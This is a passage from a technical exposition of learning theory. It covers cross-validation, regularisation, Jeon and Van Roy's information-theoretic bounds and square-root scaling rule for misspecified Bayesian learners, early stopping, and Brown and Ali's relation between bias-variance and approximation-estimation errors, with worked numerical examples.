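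Each training run in V-fold cross-validation uses only a fraction 1 − 1/V of the data, so the score estimates the risk of a model trained on fewer examples and favours smaller models. In the bin example with 1,000 examples, the expected score is lowest at seven bins with two folds and at eight bins with ten folds. Choosing seven bins gives an excess risk 5 per cent above the minimum, and choosing eight gives one 0.7 per cent above it. In large samples, the excess risk remains about 6 per cent above the minimum with two folds and about 0.1 per cent above it with ten.

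Arlot and Celisse report a general oracle inequality showing that, under mild conditions, the selected model does at least as well as the best candidate trained on the smaller sample, up to a factor that tends to 1. They also warn that the most accurate estimate of risk does not always give the best selection. In experiments by Breiman and Spector, leave-one-out estimated risk best, but ten-fold cross-validation selected better models. Selection depends only on the ranking of the models near the optimum, so an error that affects all their scores equally does not change which model is selected.

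*An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) describes two types of problem such that every penalty-based method has a large error on at least one, while cross-validation has a small error on both. A method whose penalty depends only on training loss, capacity and sample size cannot distinguish two problems with the same training losses but different population risks, but a method that uses held-out examples can.

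Cross-validation is less reliable for finding the true model. Lei (2025) explains in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* that the true model and a slightly larger one have such similar risk that the usual number of test examples is too small to distinguish them reliably. The probability of choosing the wrong one therefore does not fall to zero as the sample grows. To be consistent, cross-validation must train on a fraction of the data that shrinks toward zero and test on the rest. It then behaves like BIC, whereas leave-one-out behaves like AIC.

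Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for least-squares regression, the cross-validation score estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples from the same source, not the error of the model in hand. The standard confidence intervals can be far too narrow because the folds share training examples, so their errors are correlated. The selected model's score also underestimates its error on average, because the learner chose the model for its low score. Avoiding this bias requires repeating the whole selection inside each training set.

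### Regularisation as continuous capacity control

A penalty on the size of the weights changes capacity gradually, like the weight limit that Vapnik used to build nested classes. Ridge regression minimises the average squared training error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. For a given sample, this gives the same fit as least squares with a limit on the length of the coefficient vector, and raising λ lowers the limit. Arlot and Celisse therefore treat the choice of λ as a form of model selection.

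The effect is easy to calculate for a linear target when the d inputs are uncorrelated in the sample and each has a mean square of 1. Ridge regression then divides every least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ. If B is the sum of the squared true coefficients and E = σ²d/n is the estimation error of least squares, the expected excess risk on new cases with the same inputs is

(λ²B + E)/(1 + λ)²

The first part comes from shrinking the true coefficients and the second from noise. The excess risk is smallest at λ = E/B, where it equals BE/(B + E). With 100 inputs, 200 examples, σ² = 1 and B = 1, the best λ is 0.5, which lowers the excess risk from 0.5 to 0.33 while keeping all 100 parameters.

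The lasso instead penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Ding and colleagues report that if only s of d inputs matter and the inputs are not too strongly correlated, the lasso's squared prediction error is, with high probability, at most of order σ²s ln(d)/n. With 2,000 examples, σ² = 1 and 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, this is 0.017, ignoring the constant, compared with 0.5 for the least-squares benchmark σ²d/n.

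Both guarantees depend on the strength of the penalty, and the best strength depends on unknown quantities such as the noise variance. Analysts usually choose the strength by cross-validation. *Data-driven calibration of linear estimators with minimal penalties* (2009) gives an algorithm for ridge regression and similar methods that satisfies an oracle inequality with high probability and does not require the noise variance. An earlier guarantee for generalised cross-validation, a fast approximation to leave-one-out, held only on average and only if the effective number of parameters was at most n/5.

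Tuning a penalty's strength cannot compensate for choosing the wrong kind of penalty. When a few coefficients are large and hundreds are useless, ridge regression shrinks them all, while the lasso can discard many small effects that matter together. The lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so later penalties, such as smoothly clipped absolute deviation, stop growing once a coefficient is large.

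## The split for a Bayesian learner with a restricted prior

A ridge penalty has the same effect as a Gaussian prior that favours small coefficients. A prior can also exclude some predictors, as when a learner considers only networks of a certain width. If it excludes the true predictor, the learner has a misspecification error. Jeon and Van Roy's monograph uses information theory to derive an exact formula for such a learner's estimation error when the prior is correct, and upper bounds on both errors when it is not.

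### Average error under a prior

So far the data source has been fixed but unknown, but here it is random. A function F is drawn from a probability distribution, the prior, and determines the probability of each output given its input. F could be a list of regression coefficients or a neural network. The learner receives T examples one at a time and predicts a probability distribution for each output before seeing it. Its error at each step is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one. The average error is the expected value of this divergence, averaged over the T steps.

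Because this measure averages over data sources, it can be low even when the error on an unusually difficult F is high. It also includes the learner's early predictions, so it is usually larger than the error of the last prediction.

A Bayesian learner predicts with the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their posterior probabilities. Jeon and Van Roy prove that no method has a lower expected error if F is really drawn from the learner's prior. The expected error of any other forecast is higher by the KL divergence from the posterior predictive distribution to that forecast.

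Suppose half the coins in a box land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half land heads 10 per cent of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. Before the first toss, the learner gives heads a probability of ½, which has an error of 0.368 nats for either kind of coin. If the toss lands heads, the posterior probability of a heads-biased coin is 0.9, and the learner gives heads a probability of 0.82 on the second toss. The expected error on that toss is 0.146 nats.

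### Why the error equals the information

The entropy of a random quantity is the expected value of minus the logarithm of its probability. The coin's type has two equally likely values, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average amount by which learning B reduces the entropy of A. For a Bayesian learner with the correct prior, Jeon and Van Roy prove that

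average error = I(F; data)/T

At each step, the learner's forecast is the average of the true output distribution over the posterior on F. The error at that step is the expected KL divergence from the true distribution to this average, which by a standard identity equals the mutual information between the next output and F, given the examples so far. By the chain rule for mutual information, the errors add up to the information that the whole sequence carries about F. The inputs contribute nothing to this total because their distribution does not depend on F.

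In the coin example, the first two tosses provide 0.368 + 0.146 = 0.514 nats of information about the coin's type. The total cannot exceed the entropy of the type, which is 0.693 nats, so the average error over 100 tosses is at most 0.0069 nats per toss.

When F is continuous, the total information usually grows without limit, but slowly. Suppose F is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and each output is F plus independent normal noise, also with variance 1. The information in T outputs is ½ ln(1 + T). For 1,000 outputs this is 3.45 nats, so the average error is 0.0035. The error of the last prediction is the information gained from the last output, which is about 1/(2T), or 0.0005, and agrees with the d/(2n) benchmark for a model with one parameter.

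For a neural network, the mutual information is too hard to calculate directly. Jeon and Van Roy bound it with a rate-distortion function H(ε), the smallest number of nats of information about F needed to predict with an average error of at most ε. For every ε, the learner's average error is at most H(ε)/T + ε and at least the smaller of H(ε)/T and ε. At the value of ε where H(ε)/T equals ε, the upper bound is twice the lower bound, so calculating H(ε) would determine the error to within a factor of two.

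H(ε) plays the role that the VC dimension plays in the classical bounds. Jeon and Van Roy argue that it is a better measure of difficulty because it depends on how outputs relate to inputs. A label that depends on only one of many inputs should be easier to learn than one that depends on all of them, but for the same hypothesis class the VC and Rademacher bounds are identical in both cases. A prior can express this difference, but the resulting guarantee then depends on the prior, and a learner rarely has the correct one.

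### Two bounds for a learner with the wrong prior

Let F̃ be an approximation to F that the learner's prior allows, such as a finite network that imitates an infinite one. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, prove that

average error ≤ I(F; F̃)/T + E[KL(prediction from F ‖ prediction from F̃)]

The estimation error is I(F; F̃)/T, and the misspecification error is the expected KL divergence. A more detailed approximation F̃ reduces the misspecification error. It also increases the estimation error, because it contains more information about F that the learner must acquire from the data.

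This bound applies to an unusual learner. It predicts as if F̃ were the truth, but its posterior for F̃ is the correct one given how F really generates the data. Computing that posterior would require the full model that the learner is supposed to lack. The monograph instead analyses a learner that starts from a restricted prior Q and applies Bayes' rule in the ordinary way. Its bound has an additional term,

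KL(distribution of F̃ ‖ Q)/T

and it replaces I(F; F̃) with a rate-distortion function for F̃, which can be finite even when the mutual information is not.

A simpler argument shows where the additional term comes from. Suppose a candidate has prior probability q. The Bayesian mixture gives every dataset at least q times the probability that this candidate gives it, so the mixture's total log loss is at most ln(1/q) higher than the candidate's. More generally, for any set of weights on the candidates, the mixture's total log loss is at most the weighted average of the candidates' total log losses plus the KL divergence from the weights to Q. If the weights are the distribution of F̃ given F, averaging that divergence over F gives I(F; F̃) plus the KL divergence from the overall distribution of F̃ to Q.

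Jeon and Van Roy count the additional term as misspecification error, although it shrinks with more data. In the two-term identity, the misspecification error does not depend on the sample size, so a term that shrinks with more data is part of the estimation error.

The coins illustrate both cases. A learner who believes that only 1 per cent of the coins are heads-biased has a total expected error of at most 2.31 nats, compared with 0.69 for one with the correct prior, but the average error per toss still tends to zero. A learner who is certain that every coin is tails-biased always gives heads a probability of 0.1. This is exactly right for the half of the coins that are tails-biased and has an error of 1.758 nats per toss for the others, so the expected error is 0.879 nats per toss however long the sequence.

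Both bounds concern the log loss of the averaged prediction, so they do not rule out the Bayesian failure in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, where the averaged prediction had a low log loss while the posterior favoured poor models.

### The exact identity for a training algorithm

Jeon and Van Roy's 2022 paper gives an equality instead of a bound. It concerns an algorithm such as gradient descent, which adjusts the weights of a network after each example. Let U be the current weights and F∞ the network that training would reach with unlimited data. The expected log loss on a new pair (X, Y) is then the sum of four terms:

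| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | expected log loss of the prediction from F | noise in the outputs |
| Misspecification error | I(Y; F given F∞, U, X) | what F would add for someone who already knew F∞ |
| Estimation error | I(Y; F∞ given U, X) | what F∞ would add for someone who knew only the current weights |
| Inferential error | expected KL divergence from the ideal forecast based on U to the actual one | poor use of the information in the weights |

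The identity follows from the chain rule for mutual information. It requires that training converges and that F∞ does not depend on which examples the learner saw. Jeon and Van Roy call the second assumption speculative, but they expect an effective algorithm to satisfy it. They let F∞ depend on the initial weights because the loss of a neural network is not convex.

The misspecification error in the four-term identity differs from R(g) − R(b) in the two-term identity. The learner certain that every coin is tails-biased has only one hypothesis in its class, so its whole error of 0.879 nats is misspecification error in the two-term sense. In the four-term identity, F∞ is the same for every coin, so it carries no information. An ideal forecaster who knew only F∞ would give heads a probability of ½, and that forecaster's error, 0.368 nats, is the misspecification error. The estimation error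 is zero, and the remaining 0.511 nats are inferential error.

The identity is exact, but its terms are hard to calculate because nobody knows the distribution of F∞ for a trained network. The 2022 paper assumes a convenient distribution for F∞ and sets the inferential error to zero. The 2024 bounds avoid this problem because the analyst chooses F̃.

### A wrong mean and a missing feature

Linear regression shows how differently the two kinds of wrong prior behave. The output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus normal noise of variance σ². The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and each coefficient has a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of 1/d. With the correct prior, the average error after T examples is at most

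(d/2T) ln(1 + T/(dσ²))

Suppose first that the learner's prior has the right variance but is centred on a vector μ instead of zero. The KL divergence between the two priors is d‖μ‖²/2, so the wrong mean adds at most d‖μ‖²/(2T) to the average error. Jeon and Van Roy print this bound as ‖μ‖²/(2T), which is correct when each coefficient has a prior variance of 1. The added error vanishes as T grows because the wrong prior still gives positive density to every coefficient vector.

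Now suppose that the learner's prior is centred correctly but sets the last coefficient to exactly zero, as if that input were missing. The input's real contribution to the output has variance 1/d. Dividing by 2σ² converts squared error to log loss, so the misspecification error is

1/(2dσ²)

and no amount of data reduces it. With d = 10 and σ² = 0.01, it is 5 nats. The error is this large because the learner is overconfident. It expects its predictions to miss by about 0.1, but even with the other nine coefficients exactly right they miss by about 0.33.

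The learner can correct this without using the missing input, by assuming a noise variance of σ² + 1/d. The misspecification error then falls to

½ ln(1 + 1/(dσ²))

which is 1.2 nats in the example. The point predictions are the same once the learner knows the other coefficients, so the misspecification error under squared loss is still 0.1. Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, give a general formula for the best variance of a normal forecast. It is the noise variance plus the learner's remaining uncertainty about the mean and the squared bias of its point prediction.

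The table gives upper bounds on the average error in nats, with d = 10, σ² = 0.01 and a wrong mean of length 1.

| Learner's prior | T = 1,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.046 | 0.0007 |
| Wrong mean | 0.051 | 0.0007 |
| Missing feature | 5.08 | 5.00 |
| Missing feature, larger noise variance | 1.28 | 1.20 |

The figure of 5 nats is an average over the prior. For a particular data source with last coefficient c, the misspecification error is c²/(2σ²), which is zero if the missing input has no effect and 50 nats if c is 1.

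### An infinite network learned by a finite one

The most ambitious application is a theory of how large a network should be. Jeon and Van Roy wanted a data source so complex that a larger model always helps, yet one a finite model can predict reasonably well. They chose a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many rectified linear units. The network's output determines the probability that a binary label is 1.

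One way to construct the network's output weights is to break a stick of length 1 repeatedly. Each break removes a random fraction of what is left, on average 1/(K + 1), and the length of the removed piece is the size of one unit's weight. The weight's sign and the unit's direction in the d-dimensional input space are random. A larger K spreads the weight over more units. With K = 100, the first 460 pieces contain about 99 per cent of the total length on average, and infinitely many pieces share the rest.

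The learner uses a network of n units. To bound its misspecification error, Jeon and Van Roy use Barron's method of averaging n units drawn at random according to the sizes of their weights, so the expected squared error is again at most proportional to 1/n. They also round the direction of each unit to a fine grid, so that the network contains a finite amount of information. With the best choice of grid, the bound is

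average error ≤ 3K/n + dK ln(1 + n/K) [1 + ln(36TK) + (2/d) ln(2n)]/(2T)

where 3K/n is the misspecification error and the rest is the estimation error.

The estimation error depends on width only through logarithms, whereas in most classical bounds it grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The dependence is weaker here because the n units are drawn with replacement, so units with large weights appear many times, and the learner needs to find each distinct unit's direction and weight only once. The expected number of distinct units is at most K ln(1 + n/K). With K = 100, this bound is about 240 for a network of 1,000 units and about 460 for a network of 10,000. With a million examples, increasing the width from 1,000 to 10,000 roughly doubles the bound on estimation error, from 0.029 to 0.058.

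The logarithm therefore comes from the assumed data source and is not a general property of networks. Jeon and colleagues' bound on the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters if all the weights of a deep network are independent, but it does not depend on the width if the weights are concentrated on a few units, as they are here.

The monograph extends the result to the learner that uses ordinary Bayesian updating. It constructs F̃ by randomly dividing the units of the infinite network into n groups and replacing each group with a single unit. The resulting weights follow the learner's prior exactly, so the additional KL term is zero. The new bound is 11K/n + K(d + 4) ln²(4T)/T. Its estimation error does not depend on width, but the bound is looser. With d = 10, K = 100, 3,000 units and 333,333 examples, it gives 1.20 nats, compared with 0.22 for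 the earlier bound.

### The square-root rule

A wider network takes more computation to train on each example, so with a fixed amount of computation, it can train on fewer examples. Jeon and Van Roy measure computation C as the number of parameters times the number of examples, T. A network of width n and input dimension d has about dn parameters, so C = dnT. The table shows the earlier bound for d = 10, K = 100 and C = 10¹⁰.

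| Width n | Examples T | Misspecification error | Estimation error | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.300 | 0.029 | 0.33 |
| 2,500 | 400,000 | 0.120 | 0.097 | 0.22 |
| 3,000 | 333,333 | 0.100 | 0.122 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.523 | 0.55 |

The bound is lowest at about 2,500 units. The estimation error rises steeply in the rows below that one, mainly because a wider network can be trained on fewer examples with the same computation.

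Substituting C/(dn) for T shows how the best width changes with C. Ignoring logarithms, the misspecification error is proportional to K/n and the estimation error to d²Kn/C. They balance when (dn)² is proportional to C, so the best number of parameters grows as √C. The number of examples is C divided by the number of parameters, so it also grows as √C. With a hundred times as much computation, both should increase about tenfold. The logarithms change this somewhat. At C = 10¹², the bound is lowest at about 19,000 units and 5.2 million examples, which are 8 and 13 times as many as with a hundredth of the computation.

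The rule depends on width having only a weak effect on estimation error. In Barron's 1994 bound, estimation error is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Balancing it against the misspecification error of 1/n makes the best number of examples grow as the square of the width, so parameters grow as C^(1/3) and data as C^(2/3). Jeon and Van Roy note that a 2019 bound by E, Ma and Wu gives the same exponents for a different reason, because its estimation error does not depend on width but falls only as 1/√T. They attribute the difference between these exponents and their own result to analysing the two errors together, whereas Barron bounded them separately. But the data sources also differ, since Barron's bound covers every function with a given frequency-weighted amplitude, and theirs is an average over networks in which a limited number of units have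 most of the weight.

To test the rule, Jeon and Van Roy trained finite networks on data from networks of this kind, using Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent. For each budget, they tried many combinations of width and sample size, averaged the results over many random data sources, and recorded the best combination. Under the square-root rule, the best number of parameters plotted against the best number of examples on logarithmic scales should have a slope of 1. The slope was statistically indistinguishable from 1 at the larger budgets but differed noticeably at smaller ones. The largest training sets had only about 150,000 examples, so the evidence for the rule comes from a narrow range of budgets, the largest ones tested.

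The rule also agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that the best number of parameters for a language model grows in proportion to its training data. But their fitted estimation error falls only as T^(−0.28), while the theory predicts roughly 1/T. Jeon and Van Roy suggest that better training algorithms could close this gap. Alternatively, text may be harder to learn than data from their network, in which case even an ideal learner might improve slowly.

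### Weaknesses of the argument

The square-root rule gives the width that minimises an upper bound on the error, which may not be the width that minimises the error itself. Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that their bound is tight up to logarithmic factors. The monograph gives a lower bound on the rate-distortion function only for linear regression.

The constants are loose. The infinite network's output has a variance of only ½ before it is converted to a probability, so the labels are close to coin tosses. A forecaster who always gives both labels a probability of ½ has an average error of at most 0.0625 nats. The lowest bound in the table is more than three times this, so at that budget the theorem does not guarantee that the learner does better than this forecaster, who ignores the data. Bringing the bound below 0.0625 nats takes about 18 times as much computation.

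The bound is loose partly because the proof bounds the KL divergence between two predictions by the squared difference of the networks' outputs, when an eighth of that square would be enough. Using the smaller value divides the misspecification error in the bound by eight and moves the best width at C = 10¹⁰ from about 2,500 units to about 1,000. Changes of this kind don't affect the exponent in the square-root rule, but they show that the bound can't be used to choose a particular width.

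The theory also assumes perfect Bayesian inference, which is impractical for large networks. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, whereas modern language models have many layers of a different design. The best evidence that perfect inference is a reasonable idealisation comes from experiments on smaller networks.

### How close gradient descent comes

In *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?*, Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy (2022) tested whether ordinary training needs many more examples than an ideal learner needs in theory. They generated data from random "teacher" networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of M rectified linear units, and added noise to the outputs. Both d and M ranged from 1 to 128. An ideal learner needs at most on the order of dM/ε examples to guarantee an average error of ε, up to logarithmic factors.

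The researchers trained "student" networks with Adam and used held-out examples to choose the width and decide when to stop training. They doubled the sample size until the average error over at least 32 trials fell below the target, which for most networks ranged from 1 nat to 0.01 nats. The number of examples required was almost proportional to dM. The total number of examples processed, counting repeats, grew slightly more slowly than the sample size, so this result did not depend on repeating each example more often as the sample grew.

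This is surprising, because earlier theorems show that no polynomial number of examples or steps is enough for gradient descent to learn every teacher network of this kind. Zhu and colleagues explain that those theorems concern the hardest teachers, whereas their experiments average over random ones. Random teachers are the relevant test for a theory that averages over a prior.

Even so, the experiments do not show that gradient descent is nearly optimal. At very small target errors, where a difference from the ideal learner would matter most, the number of examples grew noticeably faster than 1/ε. The benchmark dM/ε is also only an upper bound on what an ideal learner needs, and Zhu and colleagues knew of no tight lower bound for random teachers. An ideal learner might therefore need far fewer examples than Adam did.

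The students could also be wider than their teachers, so their hypothesis classes could contain the true function. The experiments therefore support the idealised treatment of estimation error in well-specified models, but they provide no direct evidence about the networks that the square-root rule describes, which are too small to represent the true function.

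## Optimisation error, and the relation to bias and variance

So far, estimation error has mostly concerned the empirical risk minimiser, the member of the class with the lowest training loss. Gradient descent usually only comes close to this predictor, because training has to stop at some point. Bottou and Bousquet therefore let training return any predictor whose training loss is within a tolerance ρ of the minimum. Write f for the predictor that training returns and h for the empirical risk minimiser. With b and g again standing for the Bayes predictor and the best-in-class predictor, the excess risk of f is

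R(f) − R(b) = [R(g) − R(b)] + [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(f) − R(h)]

The last bracket is the optimisation error. It is a difference in population risk, whereas ρ limits only the difference in training loss. The uniform-convergence bound gains a term ρ because the training loss of f can exceed that of h by up to ρ. The sum of estimation error and optimisation error is therefore at most ρ plus twice the largest gap between population risk and empirical risk. If twice this gap is 0.1, lowering ρ from 0.001 to 0.000001 improves the bound by only about 1 per cent.

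### Small-scale and large-scale problems

A learner with a limited supply of examples and limited computing time can choose the class, the number of examples to train on and the tolerance. Bottou and Bousquet summarise how each choice typically affects the errors and the computing time.

| | Larger class | More examples | Looser tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification error | falls | no effect | no effect |
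| Estimation error | rises | falls | no effect |
| Optimisation error | varies | varies | rises |
| Computing time | rises | rises | falls |

Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if the number of available examples limits learning, and large-scale if computing time does. In a small-scale problem, the learner can train until the optimisation error is negligible, which leaves the trade-off between misspecification error and estimation error. In a large-scale problem, a looser optimisation tolerance can lower the total error, because the time it saves allows the learner to process more examples. A problem with ten thousand examples can be large-scale if the model is slow enough to train.

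### Why a poor optimiser can be the better learner

Ordinary gradient descent computes the gradient over all the training examples before each step. Stochastic gradient descent uses one randomly chosen example per update, so with a million examples it makes about a million updates in the time that gradient descent takes one step. But because a single example gives only a noisy direction, it must take smaller and smaller steps. The gap between its training loss and the minimum therefore shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of updates, whereas gradient descent shrinks that gap by a constant factor at every step.

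To get within ε of the misspecification error, the learner needs an optimisation tolerance of about ε and enough examples. If estimation error falls as (d/n)^α, ignoring logarithms, the number of examples must grow as 1/ε^(1/α). Each step of gradient descent then takes proportionally longer, while the time for a stochastic gradient descent update doesn't depend on the number of examples. The table uses Bottou and Bousquet's bounds to show how many times longer each method takes when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

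| Target | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss above its minimum, fixed sample | 1.5 | 10 |
| Error on new data, fast rate (α = 1) | 22.5 | 10 |
| Error on new data, slow rate (α = ½) | 225 | 10 |

Stochastic gradient descent is the worse method for minimising training loss and the better one for reducing error on new data.

These ratios leave out constants, which can reverse the ranking. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the training loss. Gradient descent takes time proportional to κ, and stochastic gradient descent takes time proportional to κ². For a well-specified model under log loss with κ = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bounds make gradient descent about twice as fast as stochastic gradient descent at the fast rate, but make stochastic gradient descent about 480 times as fast as gradient descent at the slow rate. Methods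 that rescale each step by the curvature remove the dependence on κ but barely change how the time depends on ε. The analysis also assumes a convex training loss, which neural networks do not have, and it keeps the class fixed, so it does not determine how large a model to train.

### Early stopping and negative optimisation error

A predictor with a higher training loss than the empirical risk minimiser can still have a lower population risk, and the optimisation error is then negative.

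The earlier ridge regression example shows this exactly. It had 100 uncorrelated inputs, 200 examples, a noise variance of 1, and true coefficients whose squares sum to 1. Suppose gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the least-squares solution. After t steps, every coefficient is 1 − 0.9ᵗ times its least-squares value.

| Steps | Expected training loss | Excess risk | Optimisation error |
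|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.715 | 0.815 | 0.315 |
| 10 | 0.682 | 0.334 | −0.166 |
| 20 | 0.522 | 0.401 | −0.099 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The least-squares coefficients contain a lot of noise, and stopping after ten steps shrinks them by about a third, which gives almost the same excess risk as the best ridge penalty. Early stopping and ridge regression are not equivalent when the inputs are correlated, but they stay related. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove that for any smooth convex training loss, each stopping time can be matched with a ridge-type penalty so that the two coefficient vectors point within 45 degrees of each other. The ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

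Early stopping already lowered the error of neural networks in the 1990s. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, trained a network with only four hidden units on handwritten digits, after flipping each pixel with probability 0.2. The error on held-out digits was lowest after about 100 iterations, although the training loss kept falling after that.

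In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles trained networks of 2 to 800 hidden units on seven tasks, with between 100 and 1,000 training examples. Networks that were too large did worse on only three of the tasks, and the loss of accuracy was small. On a task of pronouncing English text, they compared an 800-unit network at each stage of training with the best smaller networks, and found that its predictions were closest first to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one. Stopping early therefore had much the same effect as choosing a smaller network. On an artificial curve-fitting problem with no limit on computing time, ordinary gradient descent did better than conjugate gradient, a more powerful optimiser that reached a lower training error but overfitted more.

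Logistic regression with more parameters than examples is an extreme case. Some set of coefficients classifies every training example correctly, even if the labels are noisy. Scaling up those coefficients makes the predicted probabilities more confident and lowers the training loss further, so the loss has no minimum and the coefficients keep growing as training continues. On new data, some of these confident predictions are wrong. Wu and colleagues prove that the population log loss goes to infinity as training continues. They also prove that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time approaches the Bayes risk as the sample grows, for every well-specified problem of the kind they study. Their stopping time depends on the true coefficients, so the theorem doesn't give a way to find it. In practice, analysts usually stop when the loss on held-out examples begins to rise.

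### The bias-variance decomposition

Early stopping also illustrates a different way of splitting the error. Geman and colleagues imagine training the same learner on many samples of the same size. Write a(x) for its average prediction at input x. Under squared loss,

E[(f(x) − b(x))²] = (a(x) − b(x))² + E[(f(x) − a(x))²]

where E is the average over training samples. The cross-product vanishes because f(x) − a(x) averages to zero. Averaged over the inputs, the first term on the right is the bias (strictly, the squared bias) and the second is the variance. Adding the Bayes risk gives the expected population risk.

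Misspecification error depends on the best predictor in the class, whereas bias depends on the average of the predictors the learner produces. This makes bias easier to measure in a simulation. Geman and colleagues drew 100 independent samples of 100 points each, with labels that depended on whether a point lay above or below a sine curve. They trained a nearest-neighbour learner on each sample, averaged the predictions across samples, and compared the average with the known target. Using more neighbours raised the bias and lowered the variance. Two or three neighbours worked best when the labels had no noise, and eight or nine worked best when the labels were noisy.

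Geman and colleagues concluded that low bias leads to high variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* objects that the decomposition does not force one term to rise when the other falls, and reports that the variance of neural networks can fall as they become wider.

### How the two splits fit together

Many textbooks, lecture notes and papers, including Barron's 1994 paper, treat bias as another name for misspecification error and variance as another name for estimation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, give the exact relation:

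bias = misspecification error + estimation bias

variance = optimisation error + estimation variance

Estimation bias is R(a) − R(g), the risk of the average predictor minus that of the best-in-class predictor. Estimation variance is the expected value of R(h) − R(a), where h is again the empirical risk minimiser. The two add up to the expected estimation error.

The proof for squared loss uses the fact that the bias equals R(a) − R(b) and the variance equals the expected value of R(f) − R(a). Subtracting and adding R(g) splits the bias into the two terms above, and subtracting and adding R(h) splits the variance in the same way.

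In the early-stopping example, the true relationship is linear, so the misspecification error is zero. After ten steps, the coefficients are on average too small, which gives a bias of 0.122, all of it estimation bias. This bias comes entirely from stopping early, since it tends to zero if training continues. So estimation bias does not always result from a shortage of data, despite its name. The variance is 0.212, the sum of an optimisation error of −0.166 and an estimation variance of 0.378.

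Brown and Ali prove the theorem for a family of losses called Bregman divergences, which includes squared loss and KL divergence. For KL divergence, the central predictor averages the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, exponentiates the averages, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If half the training samples lead to a forecast of 0.9 and half to a forecast of 0.5, the central forecast is 0.75, whereas the ordinary average is 0.7. For zero-one loss, the bias-variance decomposition does not hold in this form, although the corresponding differences in risk can still be split in the same way.

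### An average that lies outside the class

Misspecification error cannot be negative, but estimation bias can, because the average predictor need not belong to the class. Brown and Ali illustrate this with regression stumps, which predict one constant below a threshold and another above it. One of their stumps predicts 6.1 below 1.6 and 9 above. The other predicts 7 below 2.1 and 9.8 above. Their average has three levels:

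| Input | Stump 1 | Stump 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | 6.1 | 7 | 6.55 |
| 1.6 to 2.1 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Above 2.1 | 9 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

No single stump can produce three levels. Suppose that the true function is this average, that the inputs are uniform from 0 to 3, and that training returns each stump half the time. The bias is then zero, but the best stump, which predicts 6.55 below 1.6 and 8.9 above, has a mean squared error of 0.21. The misspecification error is therefore 0.21 and the estimation bias is −0.21. An analyst who measured capacity by bias would wrongly conclude that stumps were flexible enough for this target.

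The variance is 0.323 and accounts for the entire expected excess risk. With no optimisation error, subtracting the misspecification error of 0.21 leaves an estimation error of 0.113. An empirical risk minimiser cannot have negative estimation error, so a negative estimation bias comes with an estimation variance at least as large in magnitude. Averaging the two stumps, a form of improper learning, would remove the variance.

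Brown and Ali also looked for negative estimation bias in simulations. The target was x + 5 sin(2x) for x from 0 to 15, with noise of standard deviation 3. They trained regression trees of increasing depth on 1,000 samples of 100 points each. Beyond a depth of 6, the bias was close to zero, but their estimate of the misspecification error stayed above zero and the estimation bias was negative. Nearest-neighbour learners gave similar results as the number of neighbours fell.

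This experiment is weaker evidence than the stumps. Brown and Ali used the best of the 1,000 trained models as the best-in-class predictor, which overstates the misspecification error if the class contains all trees of the given depth. A tree of depth 6 can divide the interval into 64 equal bins, which gives a misspecification error of about 0.23 by the earlier formula for bins. The noise variance is 9, so a deep tree that fits nearly every training point separately has an excess risk of roughly 9. Even the best of 1,000 such trees is probably far from the best possible tree. The simulation shows that the average of many trees can beat every one of them, but it doesn't show that the class of deep trees is too small for this target.

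### When the two splits coincide

Estimation bias cannot be negative if the central predictor always belongs to the class. Under squared loss, this condition holds for linear models with unrestricted coefficients, because an average of linear functions is linear. It also holds for logistic regression under log loss, because averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling gives another logistic regression.

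For ordinary least squares, Brown and Ali state that estimation bias and optimisation error are both zero. Bias then equals misspecification error, and variance equals expected estimation error. The earlier bin example, with the same number of examples in every bin, is one such case. A ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients, which usually adds a positive estimation bias, so the two equalities no longer hold.

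The equality for least squares requires the average fitted line to be the best line. This holds if the true relationship is linear, or if the inputs are the same in every sample and in the new cases. Otherwise the equality is only approximate. In the earlier example of a line fitted to x² on the interval from 0 to 1, suppose the learner has two random examples. The line through inputs x₁ and x₂ has slope x₁ + x₂ and intercept −x₁x₂, so the average line is x − 1/4, while the best line is x − 1/6. The bias is 1/80, which is the sum of the misspecification error of 1/180 and an estimation bias of 1/144. With larger samples, the estimation bias shrinks towards zero.

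### Different names in research on uncertainty

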